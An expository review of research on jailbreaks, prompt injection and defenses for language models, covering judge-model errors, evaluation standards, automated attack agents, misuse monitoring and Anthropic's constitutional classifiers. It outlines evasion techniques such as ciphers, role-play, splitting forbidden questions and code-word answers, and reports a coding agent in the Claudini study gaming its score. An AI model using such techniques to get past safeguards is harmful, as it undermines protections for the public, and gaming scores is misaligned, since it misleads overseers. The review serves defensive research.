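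The lack of a formula for harm also makes the problem harder to solve. An automated attack works by increasing a number, so researchers use a stand-in for harm, such as the probability that the answer begins "Sure, I can help you with that". A model can begin this way and then say nothing useful. Adversarial training worked for images because a program could quickly find something close to the worst alteration. Rando and colleagues point out that for text, designers mostly train against known attacks, and nobody can compute how much protection this gives.

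The judge model can also distort tests of defenses. Suppose a defense uses the same judge as a filter and blocks every answer the judge flags as harmful. The test will report perfect safety even if the judge misses some harmful answers and lets them through. An attack that succeeds against the chatbot can also be recorded as a failure because it confuses the judge too. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a published test.

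Some researchers think jailbreaks are the simpler problem because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, not get every input right. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones and combine the answers.

Their complaint is less convincing for prompt injection. The space of possible attacks is just as large, but it is often clear whether an attack succeeded, because a program can check, for example, whether the assistant sent an email. They acknowledge this and point instead to the difficulty of building realistic test environments.

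The 2025 paper warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a new title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. This title claims more than the new abstract, which says only that the work "may be failing" to produce meaningful progress. It also claims more than the evidence in the previous section supports, since some newer models took much more effort to attack. The 2025 paper is more careful in saying that newer models may be harder to attack on average but that researchers have "barely improved" security in the worst case, which fits the evidence well.

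### A secret key as a test problem

One proposed remedy replaces "harmful" with a narrow goal that a program can check. For example, a developer could put a random secret key in a model's instructions and tell the model never to reveal it. The attacker may type anything and wins by submitting the correct key.

This would remove the need for a judge. If the key is 128 bits long, a blind guess has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right, so anyone who submits the right key almost certainly got it from the model. This holds whether the model printed the key, spelled it backwards or hid it in a poem. Other researchers could rerun the test on an open model years later and get comparable results. The test would also need to check that the model still does useful work, because a model that refuses every request would never reveal the key.

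The value of a solution is harder to judge. A designer might find a trick that works for one short string of characters but fails for knowledge of dangerous biology, which has no clear boundary and overlaps with what a medical student needs to know. The image defenses are a reason to expect this, because they improved the measured score without protecting against a line drawn across a digit. But a model that can't keep a short string secret when told to is unlikely to protect anything more complicated.

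### The case for a toy problem

The same reasoning is the main defense of the small-perturbation problem. An attacker who may alter a picture in any way that preserves its content may also alter it slightly, so a model that fails against slight changes fails against this attacker too. Resisting slight changes is therefore necessary for real robustness, though not sufficient. Rando and colleagues conclude that if researchers can't solve carefully limited problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

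The argument holds when an attacker can see the model's weights. It is weaker when a company keeps them secret, because attackers may be unable to find a slight change that works. The company could then be safe enough in practice without meeting the "necessary" condition.

A fixed limit also allowed researchers to prove each other wrong. When Athalye and colleagues reduced a defense to 0% accuracy at 8/255, its designers couldn't reply that the attack broke the rules, because they had accepted that limit themselves. Without the toy problem, there would probably be no record of failed defenses to learn from.

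Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made a different case, based on long-term risk. They designed a questionnaire to help researchers judge whether their work reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, and filled it in for Mądry and colleagues' paper on adversarial training. They mainly argued that an AI system pursuing an imperfect measure of what people want will act like a white-box attacker on that measure and find its flaws (an idea examined in a later section). They accepted that limits on pixel changes might be irrelevant in that setting, but thought the training method could carry over.

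They also marked two warnings on the form. They thought it implausible that any practical system would ever be much better than people at this task. The second warning was that adversarial training competes with other things developers want. It lowers ordinary accuracy and takes considerably more compute, so most people who use image classifiers in practice do without it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika count the accuracy lost to adversarial training partly in its favor. They want safety research to make systems safer without making them more capable, and adversarial training does that. But a method can't make AI systems safer if developers won't use it, and Hendrycks and Mazeika could only hope that companies would come to think the protection worth the lost accuracy.

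In the same paper they rated a dozen research problems from one to three on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Adversarial robustness got three, two and one. It scored low on neglectedness because so many people were already working on it. Honesty in AI systems got three, two and three. These are rough guesses, but they show how a problem can be worth solving and still be a poor choice for the next researcher, a distinction that people in the debate tend to miss.

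### Would more capable models solve it anyway?

Even an important problem may not need dedicated researchers if ordinary progress in AI will solve it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this for many safety benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote this paper, so the two papers are not independent support.

The team first combined chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number for general capability. They then ranked the models by that number and by their score on a safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For image models, they measured capability by ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

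| Test of robustness | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that had fooled earlier models (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Text questions written to fool earlier models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Text with typos, paraphrases and similar changes (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Projected gradient descent on ImageNet | −41.8% |
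| Jailbreaks written by a language model (TAP) | −42.8% |

More capable models did much better on the first three tests, so researchers who worked on those could largely have waited. The models did slightly worse, if anything, on the other four. Ren and colleagues note that people make much the same verbal arguments for all of these tests, and that only measurement showed which ones improve with capability.

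All 63 image models had been through adversarial training, which gives up ordinary accuracy to gain robustness. A negative correlation among them therefore partly reflects how much accuracy each designer gave up, and doesn't show that better image models become easier to fool. The jailbreaks were a static test set, prepared in advance on other models, so the results on them provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

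The study also predates the reasoning models discussed in the previous section, whose partial gains in robustness came from something developers wanted anyway. General progress has so far improved robustness without solving it, so it did not make researchers' direct work on the problem a waste of time.

### Simplify the problem or study real attacks?

The critics' advice conflicts, because research problems are rarely both practical and well defined. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from a real system and what its attackers actually do. In 2022 Carlini asked for more attacks and defenses "on practical systems". Three years later, Rando and colleagues, including Carlini, recommended formal, well-defined subproblems for anyone who wants to advance scientific understanding.

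Rando and colleagues argue that research on real vulnerabilities and research meant to advance understanding are both legitimate but need different standards. A paper should state which kind it is, and reviewers should judge it accordingly. If someone gets a popular chatbot to help with a crime, the result is useful even if nobody can measure "harmfulness" exactly. If someone proposes a new way to guard a secret key, the key doesn't have to be valuable to criminals, but the paper should explain why the method might work for other secrets.

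This request is sensible, and would have exposed many of the image papers that claimed to protect self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues made nearly the same request in 2018, when they asked authors either to adopt a realistic threat model or to give another specific reason for studying small perturbations. Most of the papers in Apruzzese and colleagues' survey appeared after that, and four fifths of them did not experiment on a real system, although the survey found a growing number of papers with realistic attackers.

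A statement of purpose also can't fix how researchers distribute their effort. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each of the 88 papers was sound on its own. Dozens of authors can each give a good reason for testing a defense on images, and the field will still have almost nobody working on phishing.

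## Would stricter evaluation have prevented the failures?

Stricter evaluation would probably have exposed most of the failed image defenses before publication. Researchers later checked the attacks that designers had used to test thirteen published defenses, and found that in eleven cases the attacks were too weak to support the designers' claims. But better tests would not have produced working defenses, and language models are much harder to test than image classifiers.

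### What a strict test buys

In the 2019 talk *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared three years of progress in generating images with six years of work on adversarial examples, which he called "less impressive". He then asked whether the field had made any progress at all. Anyone can see that generated images have improved, but a defense that works and one that doesn't can look the same until someone attacks them properly.

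Suppose researchers propose 100 defenses, 5 of which work, and publish every defense that passes a test. For simplicity, suppose the working ones always pass.

| Test | Working defenses published | Bad defenses published | Share of published defenses that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (passes 60% of bad defenses) | 5 | 57 | 8% |
| Strict (passes 5% of bad defenses) | 5 | about 5 | 51% |

In this invented example, only about one in twelve published defenses works when the field uses the weak test. The strict test raises that to about one in two, so researchers waste much less time building on ideas that never worked. The example shows how a field can fill up with bad defenses even if everyone is honest.

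They also show how strict a test has to be when most ideas are bad. For nine in ten published defenses to work, the test could pass no more than about one in every 170 bad defenses.

However, both rows of the table contain the same five working defenses. A strict test can help indirectly if researchers drop the defenses that fail and work on those that pass. Something like this may have happened with CIFAR-10 after designers got a good standard test and a public leaderboard in 2020, but the gains since then have not solved the problem.

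### The 2019 guidelines and what came after

The main attempt to raise standards was *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in which Carlini and colleagues asked designers to try "as hard as possible" to break their own work. Designers were to state a precise threat model, build attacks for their particular defense, and release their code and trained models. A checklist of common flaws followed, which included the warning signs described earlier, such as a one-step attack that beats a many-step one. It also recommended some further checks:

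- Keep raising the limit on changes until the attack succeeds every time. If it never does, something is wrong with the attack.
- Compare attacks image by image, because an average can hide cases where a weaker attack succeeded and the supposedly stronger one failed.
- Try at least 10,000 random changes to each image, which should succeed less often than the real attack.
- Run any new attack on a defense that is known to be broken, or on a model broken on purpose, to confirm that the attack works.

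Some later defenses failed because their designers and reviewers ignored such checks. Sabre's published results, for example, violated the checklist's rule that very large changes to an input should reduce accuracy to chance.

This explanation fits most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 less well, because their designers had tried adaptive attacks. The guidelines warned against running existing attacks unchanged, but many designers did little more than reuse attacks adapted to earlier defenses. The advice was right, but following it required designers to work out what would defeat their own idea, which a checklist can't do for them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this limit, calling the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and noting that one of the strongest known defenses, the original adversarially trained model, did not satisfy all of them.

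Carlini and colleagues expected designers to start making different mistakes and planned to keep their list up to date. In a copy of their online repository, the changelog has only two entries, one for the first release and one about author order.

### Testing the attack instead of the defense

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) turned the idea of a deliberately broken model into a routine test. The tester plants an error in the defended model and checks whether the designer's attack can find it.

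For each image, the tester makes many randomly altered copies, some well inside the attacker's limit and some exactly at it. The tester replaces only the network's last layer, training the new one to tell the two groups apart. If the new layer does this perfectly, the modified model gives every copy at the limit a different label from the original image, so each of those copies is an adversarial example that the attacker is allowed to use. The tester then runs the designer's attack on the modified model. If the attack finds no adversarial example, its failure on the real defense is no evidence that the defense works.

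The tester also tries random changes, because finding an error that random guessing would also find is weak evidence that the attack works. For defenses with a detector, a second version of the test requires the attack to find an altered image that the detector *does* flag. This exposes attacks that pass only because they ignore the detector.

The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks, which passed the test.

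This is the best evidence that stricter evaluation would have prevented many false claims, because the designers could have run the test themselves without inventing a better attack. But the result is retrospective, and most of the thirteen defenses were already known to be broken, so it doesn't show how often the test would catch a bad defense in general. An attack can also find the planted errors and still miss the ones that matter.

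### No reliable automatic attack on language models

A tester can also plant known errors for a language model, but Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that automated attacks on chatbots often miss them. The best tests still rely on people or a lot of computing power.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tried to make adaptive testing of prompt-injection defenses cheap enough for everyone. Their program prompts a language model to study which planted instructions have worked best, guess what kind of defense is active and write a new attempt. The only feedback it uses is how often each attempt succeeds. On an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo got past four of the five defenses that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks. The filter PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against it 28% of the time.

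Designers began using AutoDojo within months, and their results show its limits. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, tried AutoDojo on a newer model and found that it did little better than the original fixed attacks. The paper left the result out of its main tests because AutoDojo challenged the defense so little. A less careful paper could have reported the same result as evidence that its defense worked.

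*CoDeL* (2026) reports that AutoDojo succeeded 8% of the time against the paper's own defense and 19% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Nasr and colleagues ran a more intensive search against Meta-SecAlign and succeeded 96% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies' setups differ, but withstanding AutoDojo is weak evidence that a defense would withstand a determined attacker.

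### Judges that are wrong in both directions

Most jailbreak studies rely on judge models, which add errors of their own. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four open models, produced with five kinds of attack. One judge had flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, about 22%. Four other judges did little better than guessing on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

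The "coin flip" in the title somewhat overstates the problem. The sample left out every answer the first judge had scored as safe. Many of those were outright refusals or other easy cases, so these judges would probably be right more often on a model's full output. But an attack success rate counts the answers a judge flags, so mistakes among flagged answers matter most.

These mistakes especially inflate the success rates of attacks that make many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An attack that tries 10,000 variations of a request will produce about ten false alarms. If any flagged answer counts as a success, the attack will be scored as a jailbreak even if the model never misbehaved. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 random variations. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected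 for false alarms.

Asking several judges doesn't solve this, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Requiring several flagged answers before counting a success helps more, as does using only requests that judges handle well. But even on the 41 requests they handled best, the judges averaged only 70% accuracy.

Judges can also miss harmful answers. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judges the same instructions and the same 900 answers to jailbreak attempts, then repeated the experiment with answers from another model. The table shows how often six of the judges decided the model had given the harmful information.

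| Judge | First model's answers | Second model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| gemma-2-9b | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

The first three are small models that researchers can run for free on their own computers. They tended to label a harmful answer "evasive" if it was framed as a story or a history lesson. Llama-3.1-8B labeled none of the second model's answers harmful, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them because most were refusals. A researcher who checked only the overall agreement would have trusted this judge and declared the model safe. Printing the number of answers in each category would easily have revealed the problem.

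Without the three small judges, the highest figure was still about two to three times the lowest. In a smaller sample, human raters found more harmful answers than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so even a capable judge may undercount them.

The two studies are compatible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at answers a judge had flagged, so it could find false alarms but not the harmful answers the judge had missed. Whether a published attack success rate is too high or too low therefore depends on the judge, the attack and the model.

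An attacker can also target the judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of an answer raised the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Text designed to fool the judge led some judges to pass every harmful answer as safe.

Tests of prompt injection can avoid much of this trouble. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses AgentDojo partly because the benchmark checks what the assistant changed instead of relying on a judge.

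### Commercial systems that change

Unannounced updates are one obstacle to testing commercial models. *Position*, the paper by Rando and colleagues, points out that a hosted service may also combine a model with filters and other protections, so researchers can't tell which part they are testing.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left commercial models out of its tests of judges partly because updates would make the results hard to repeat. It also reports that submitting harmful requests often got the researchers' accounts suspended. The bans may well stop attackers, but they also stop people from checking how well the model resists attacks.

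### AI agents as testers

Breaking defenses has been slow work for a few specialists. If AI agents could do it cheaply, designers and reviewers could test every defense before publication.

AutoAdvExBench, which Carlini and colleagues built from ten years of papers, measures how close agents are to breaking defenses on their own. It contains 51 implementations of image defenses from real research code and 24 from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defenses to be easy for students to understand. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, which it has to alter within the usual limits. It succeeds if the model's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

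In the final version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defenses and Opus 4 broke 30%.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. In an earlier version of the study, the best agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses into a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense.

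Even the best combination would have been a weak test for publication. It failed to break 63% of the real defenses, close to the 60% pass rate of the weak test in the example above. The comparison is rough because some of these defenses may deserve to pass, and because the team sometimes used simplified versions, so breaking one doesn't always refute the original paper. The scores are also from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. The project's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, list no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they don't show how many of the defenses a current agent would break.

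### Should every defense have to survive an AI agent?

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov et al., 2026) had coding agents design better general-purpose attack algorithms for language models, a more ambitious task than breaking one defense at a time. Each agent started with more than 30 published methods and their scores. It proposed a new method, wrote the code, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next attempt, usually repeating this cycle about 100 times.

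The new methods beat all the old ones. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best earlier method succeeded on 48% of 40 dangerous requests that the agents had not seen. Two separate runs with Claude Opus 4.6 produced methods that succeeded on 75% and 80%. Against the largest version of Meta-SecAlign, the best new methods succeeded every time, while the best earlier automated method reached 82% even after the researchers tuned its settings. The agents had developed these new methods by trying to make unrelated models output random text.

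The agents depended heavily on earlier human work, mostly combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. They rarely invented anything new. When Opus 4.6 started with a single old method and internet access instead of the full library, its best method did far worse. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game its score, for example by trying many random starting points. The researchers caught this because the apparent gains disappeared on requests the agent had not seen.

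Panfilov and colleagues argue that attacks designed by AI agents should be the minimum test for any new defense. This is sensible when the defense's designers can give an agent the model's weights. The process is automatic, so it doesn't depend on how hard designers try to break their own work. It also makes the 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" look too strong, although the methods that beat Meta-SecAlign did so by searching better, not by adapting to that defense.

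But passing this minimum test would prove little. The attacks need the model's gradients, so outsiders can't run them on a hosted commercial system. Such automated attacks tend to produce gibberish, while many successful jailbreaks use role-play, persuasion or long conversations. The study tested one safety filter and two sizes of one hardened model, so it doesn't show what share of bad defenses the test would catch. And if designers treat the minimum test as a complete evaluation, they will repeat the mistake of the teams that copied old adaptive attacks.

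### Which reforms have evidence behind them?

Outside testing has the strongest record. Croce and Hein used standard attacks to lower nearly every robustness figure they checked, and Qi and colleagues undermined the claims for a tamper-resistant language model partly by rerunning the designers' own attacks. Outside testers also make mistakes, such as the bug in Zhang and colleagues' first evaluation, but they have less reason to want the defense to work.

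Outsiders need working code to test a defense without rebuilding it first. Carlini and colleagues noted in their 2019 evaluation guidelines that the team examining the defenses from one 2018 conference had spent five times longer rebuilding them than testing them. However, releasing code mainly helps people find errors after publication. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke all had code available, but they had already passed peer review. Old code also stops working, so designers should release the trained model and a simple script that runs it, as the guidelines recommended.

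Paid bounties are promising. In the prize competition that Nasr and colleagues used, participants found attacks that an automated search had missed. But there is little evidence on whether prizes would keep weak defenses from being published.

Changing the rules of peer review might prevent the most errors for the least money. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a paper on a defense to a mathematical proof. Someone who finds a mistake in a proof doesn't have to show that the theorem is false, but critics of a defense usually have to break it before others accept that the evaluation was flawed. Reviewers could instead ask designers to show that their attack finds planted errors, and reject the paper if the attack misses them. This would sometimes delay a defense that works, but its designers could run a better attack and resubmit.

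Conferences could also automate some basic checks. GPT-4 did this successfully for the Sabre paper, though that is only one case and Carlini already knew something was wrong. For jailbreaks, Bin Safi proposes that every paper report eight items, including the exact judge, its instructions and the number of answers in each category.

Governments have started to ask for adversarial testing but have said little about how to do it. Cisco (2026), which sells security products and so has a stake in this, notes that neither the US standards agency's risk framework nor the EU AI Act's provisions for high-risk systems specifies how testers should interact with a model. A company might therefore satisfy both by running a fixed list of old attacks.

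## Can filters, monitoring and quick fixes protect a model that can be fooled?

Filters, monitoring and quick fixes can make misuse rare and difficult even when the model can be fooled, as long as a company runs the model on its own computers. They offer no protection once a developer has published the model's weights. These system-level mitigations, meaning protections outside the model, work best against people who need many answers and must avoid getting caught. By 2026, they differed greatly between companies.

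### Catching the attacker instead of blocking every attack

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that an AI company might be able to prevent catastrophic misuse even if its models were no more robust than GPT-4. His main example was a small group that wants to build a biological weapon but lacks top experts. He assumed that such a group would often get stuck and need the equivalent of many hours of advice. That would take at least hundreds of questions, and each one would give the company another chance to catch the group.

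Greenblatt's company would first remove sensitive biology from the main model's training data. Customers who need biology would use a separate service, prove their identity with something like a passport, and pay perhaps five times as much. Several monitoring models would check the questions and answers. One might read only the answers, and another might read a paraphrase of the conversation, so that a single trick is less likely to fool them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges, ban anyone who tried to build a weapon or jailbreak the model, and report would-be terrorists to the FBI.

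Even quite poor monitors could catch an attacker who asks many dangerous questions. Greenblatt supposed that people can read only 0.1% of all questions, and that the monitors pick out 5% of a skilled attacker's dangerous ones. The company would then have about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching an attacker who asked 100 such questions.

This calculation assumes that each question has an independent 5% chance of detection. Suppose instead that 5% of attackers use wording the monitors always flag, and the rest have found wording the monitors always miss. The monitors still flag 5% of dangerous questions, but 95% of the attackers finish their work. To prevent this, Greenblatt relies on the variety of monitors and on the risk of a ban for anyone who searches for such wording. His plan therefore reduces the need for adversarial robustness but doesn't remove it. People have to read more exchanges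 if the monitors are easier to fool.

The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 groups tried, each with a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped. Greenblatt proposes setting a rule in advance. For example, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into users of the service, the company would shut it down or pay for much stricter monitoring.

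He also acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough, such as a single excellent idea for a weapon. He doubted it but thought this might be the main point on which people disagreed with him. The number of questions matters a lot, because the same monitors would catch an attacker who asked ten questions instead of 100 only about 40% of the time.

Cybercrime is different because thousands of people already hack for a living, so the danger is that AI makes their work much cheaper. Greenblatt estimated that a company might only need to keep criminal requests below about 100,000 to keep the damage under $100 million. But the company can't move coding to a separate service, as it can with virology, and it may not be able to check every customer's identity, which makes bans easier to evade.

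### Two weak layers and a limit on attempts

An example shows how much a second layer and a limit on attempts can each reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 5% of attempts get past the model's own refusals, and a separate filter also misses 5%. If the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of attempts get past both. The last two columns of the table give the chance of at least one success, calculated as in the section on language models.

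| Protection | Success per attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Model and an independent filter | 0.25% | 5% | 92% |
| Model and a filter that misses half of what fools the model | 2.5% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| Model and a filter that the same prompts fool | 5% | 64% | nearly 100% |

With an independent filter and no limit on attempts, a patient attacker will probably succeed. If the company bans the attacker after 20 attempts, the chance of success falls from 92% to 5%. But the ban achieves much less if one prompt tends to fool both the model and the filter, as a request disguised as fiction might. It also achieves less if the attacker can open new accounts. Ten accounts allow 200 attempts and a 39% chance of success, and 50 accounts bring the chance back to 92%.

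Rates of about 5% are realistic for some current systems. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra.

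A single successful jailbreak may not help an attacker much, however. If building a weapon takes hundreds of answers, an attacker who has to find a new trick for each one will make many failed attempts and probably get caught. A universal jailbreak, one method that works on most or all forbidden requests, removes the need to keep searching. Companies have therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks and quickly blocking any that are found.

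### Repairing a filter after each new jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a single successful attack. The researchers presented quick repair as an alternative to perfect robustness, partly because a decade of work on image defenses had achieved little.

For each of six kinds of jailbreak, they gave a language model one example and had it write up to 1,000 imitations that asked for other harmful things. Then they trained a filter on the imitations and harmless requests. Afterwards, the same kinds of attack succeeded less than one 240th as often, on average across three chatbots. The researchers also tried variants that the filter had not seen, such as requests in Morse code when the examples had used simpler ciphers. These succeeded less than one 15th as often as before the filter was trained. Refusals of harmless requests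 rose only slightly.

The experiment assumed that the company can recognize a harmful answer after sending it. Even if it can, the first attacker still gets one. The variants also came from prepared test sets, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker studied the repaired filter and kept searching, which is how researchers broke most of the defenses described earlier. But repairs do make more work for an attacker than a published defense can, because the attacker has to start again after every update.

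### Testing Anthropic's filters with people

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed results on such filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. It allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote examples of both allowed and blocked questions and answers. The team then translated and reworded them, disguised some as known types of jailbreak, and trained two filters on the results. One filter checks what the user types, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

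Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (plausibly 3,200 to 7,400). They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but the team had run its thousands of hours of human testing only on the prototype.

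According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, 339 members of the public then spent about 3,700 hours attacking a protected version of Claude, in over 300,000 chats during one week in February 2025. For five days, nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. Then four entrants did. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered a borderline case. Successful tricks included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water". Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000.

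The demo made some things easier for attackers than they would be in real life. An automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough, while a real poisoner would have to try the recipe to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. The result shows that a motivated crowd could get past the filters on their own, but it is weak evidence of how well they would work if Anthropic had also monitored for attacks and made quick repairs.

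The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. How much this matters depends on Greenblatt's assumption about how many answers an attacker needs. A partial jailbreak is much less dangerous than a universal one if the attacker needs hundreds of answers, but the difference is small if three are enough.

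### Better filters at a fraction of the cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's older filters. They found that an attacker could get past the input filter by scattering a forbidden question across pieces of computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, which seem harmless when the output filter checks the answer alone. These disguises made the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. The researchers expected that attackers could find disguises that reduced performance less.

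The main change was a filter that reads each answer together with the question. The final system first checks the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute. It sends only the traffic that looks suspicious, about 5.5%, to a larger filter and then combines both scores.

The table compares the tested versions. An attack is high-risk if it got the model to answer at least six of eight dangerous questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

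| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk attacks found | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal check, then a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

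The figures clearly show large savings, but the gain in robustness from the last step is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours and did not answer all eight questions. However, they made far fewer attempts than on the older filters. Even if the final system were as easy to break as the oldest one, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one such attack.

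The study also found that the internal check and the larger filter made less similar mistakes than two ordinary filters did, and that together they blocked more attacks than either did alone. This result is closer to the second row of the earlier table than to the last, though the two layers' failures may still not be independent.

People have kept breaking systems of this kind. Expert testers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small filter and a larger one, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and had worked with both companies to reduce the risk. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that testers at the UK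 AI Security Institute, a government body, jailbroke every leading system they tried. But for some models, the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

Seven hours is not much for a determined group, but if a company can see the group's failed attempts during those hours, it may have time to close the account.

### Four leading models under the same attacks

Companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't help anyone compare companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

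The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These included role-play, false claims of authority, ciphers and follow-up questions. The blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random and had an experienced tester choose another 500.

The team's 360 harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks. The team first tested each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it worked on half of those, they tried the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one subject.

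| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The two low prices are averages, the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The team also estimated what a careful attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works. This estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the subject. The widely quoted claim that both "broke for under $300" therefore fits the averages but not the second estimate, though the ranking is the same under both methods. In biology, the team found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

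The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit for an attacker who draws combinations at random from this toolkit. None of 1,000 draws worked, so it is unlikely that more than about 0.3% of all combinations work. But the 100 million combinations could still include about 300,000 that do.

An automatic judge scored the answers. Compared with human labels, it missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 2% of other answers, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low. The team checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

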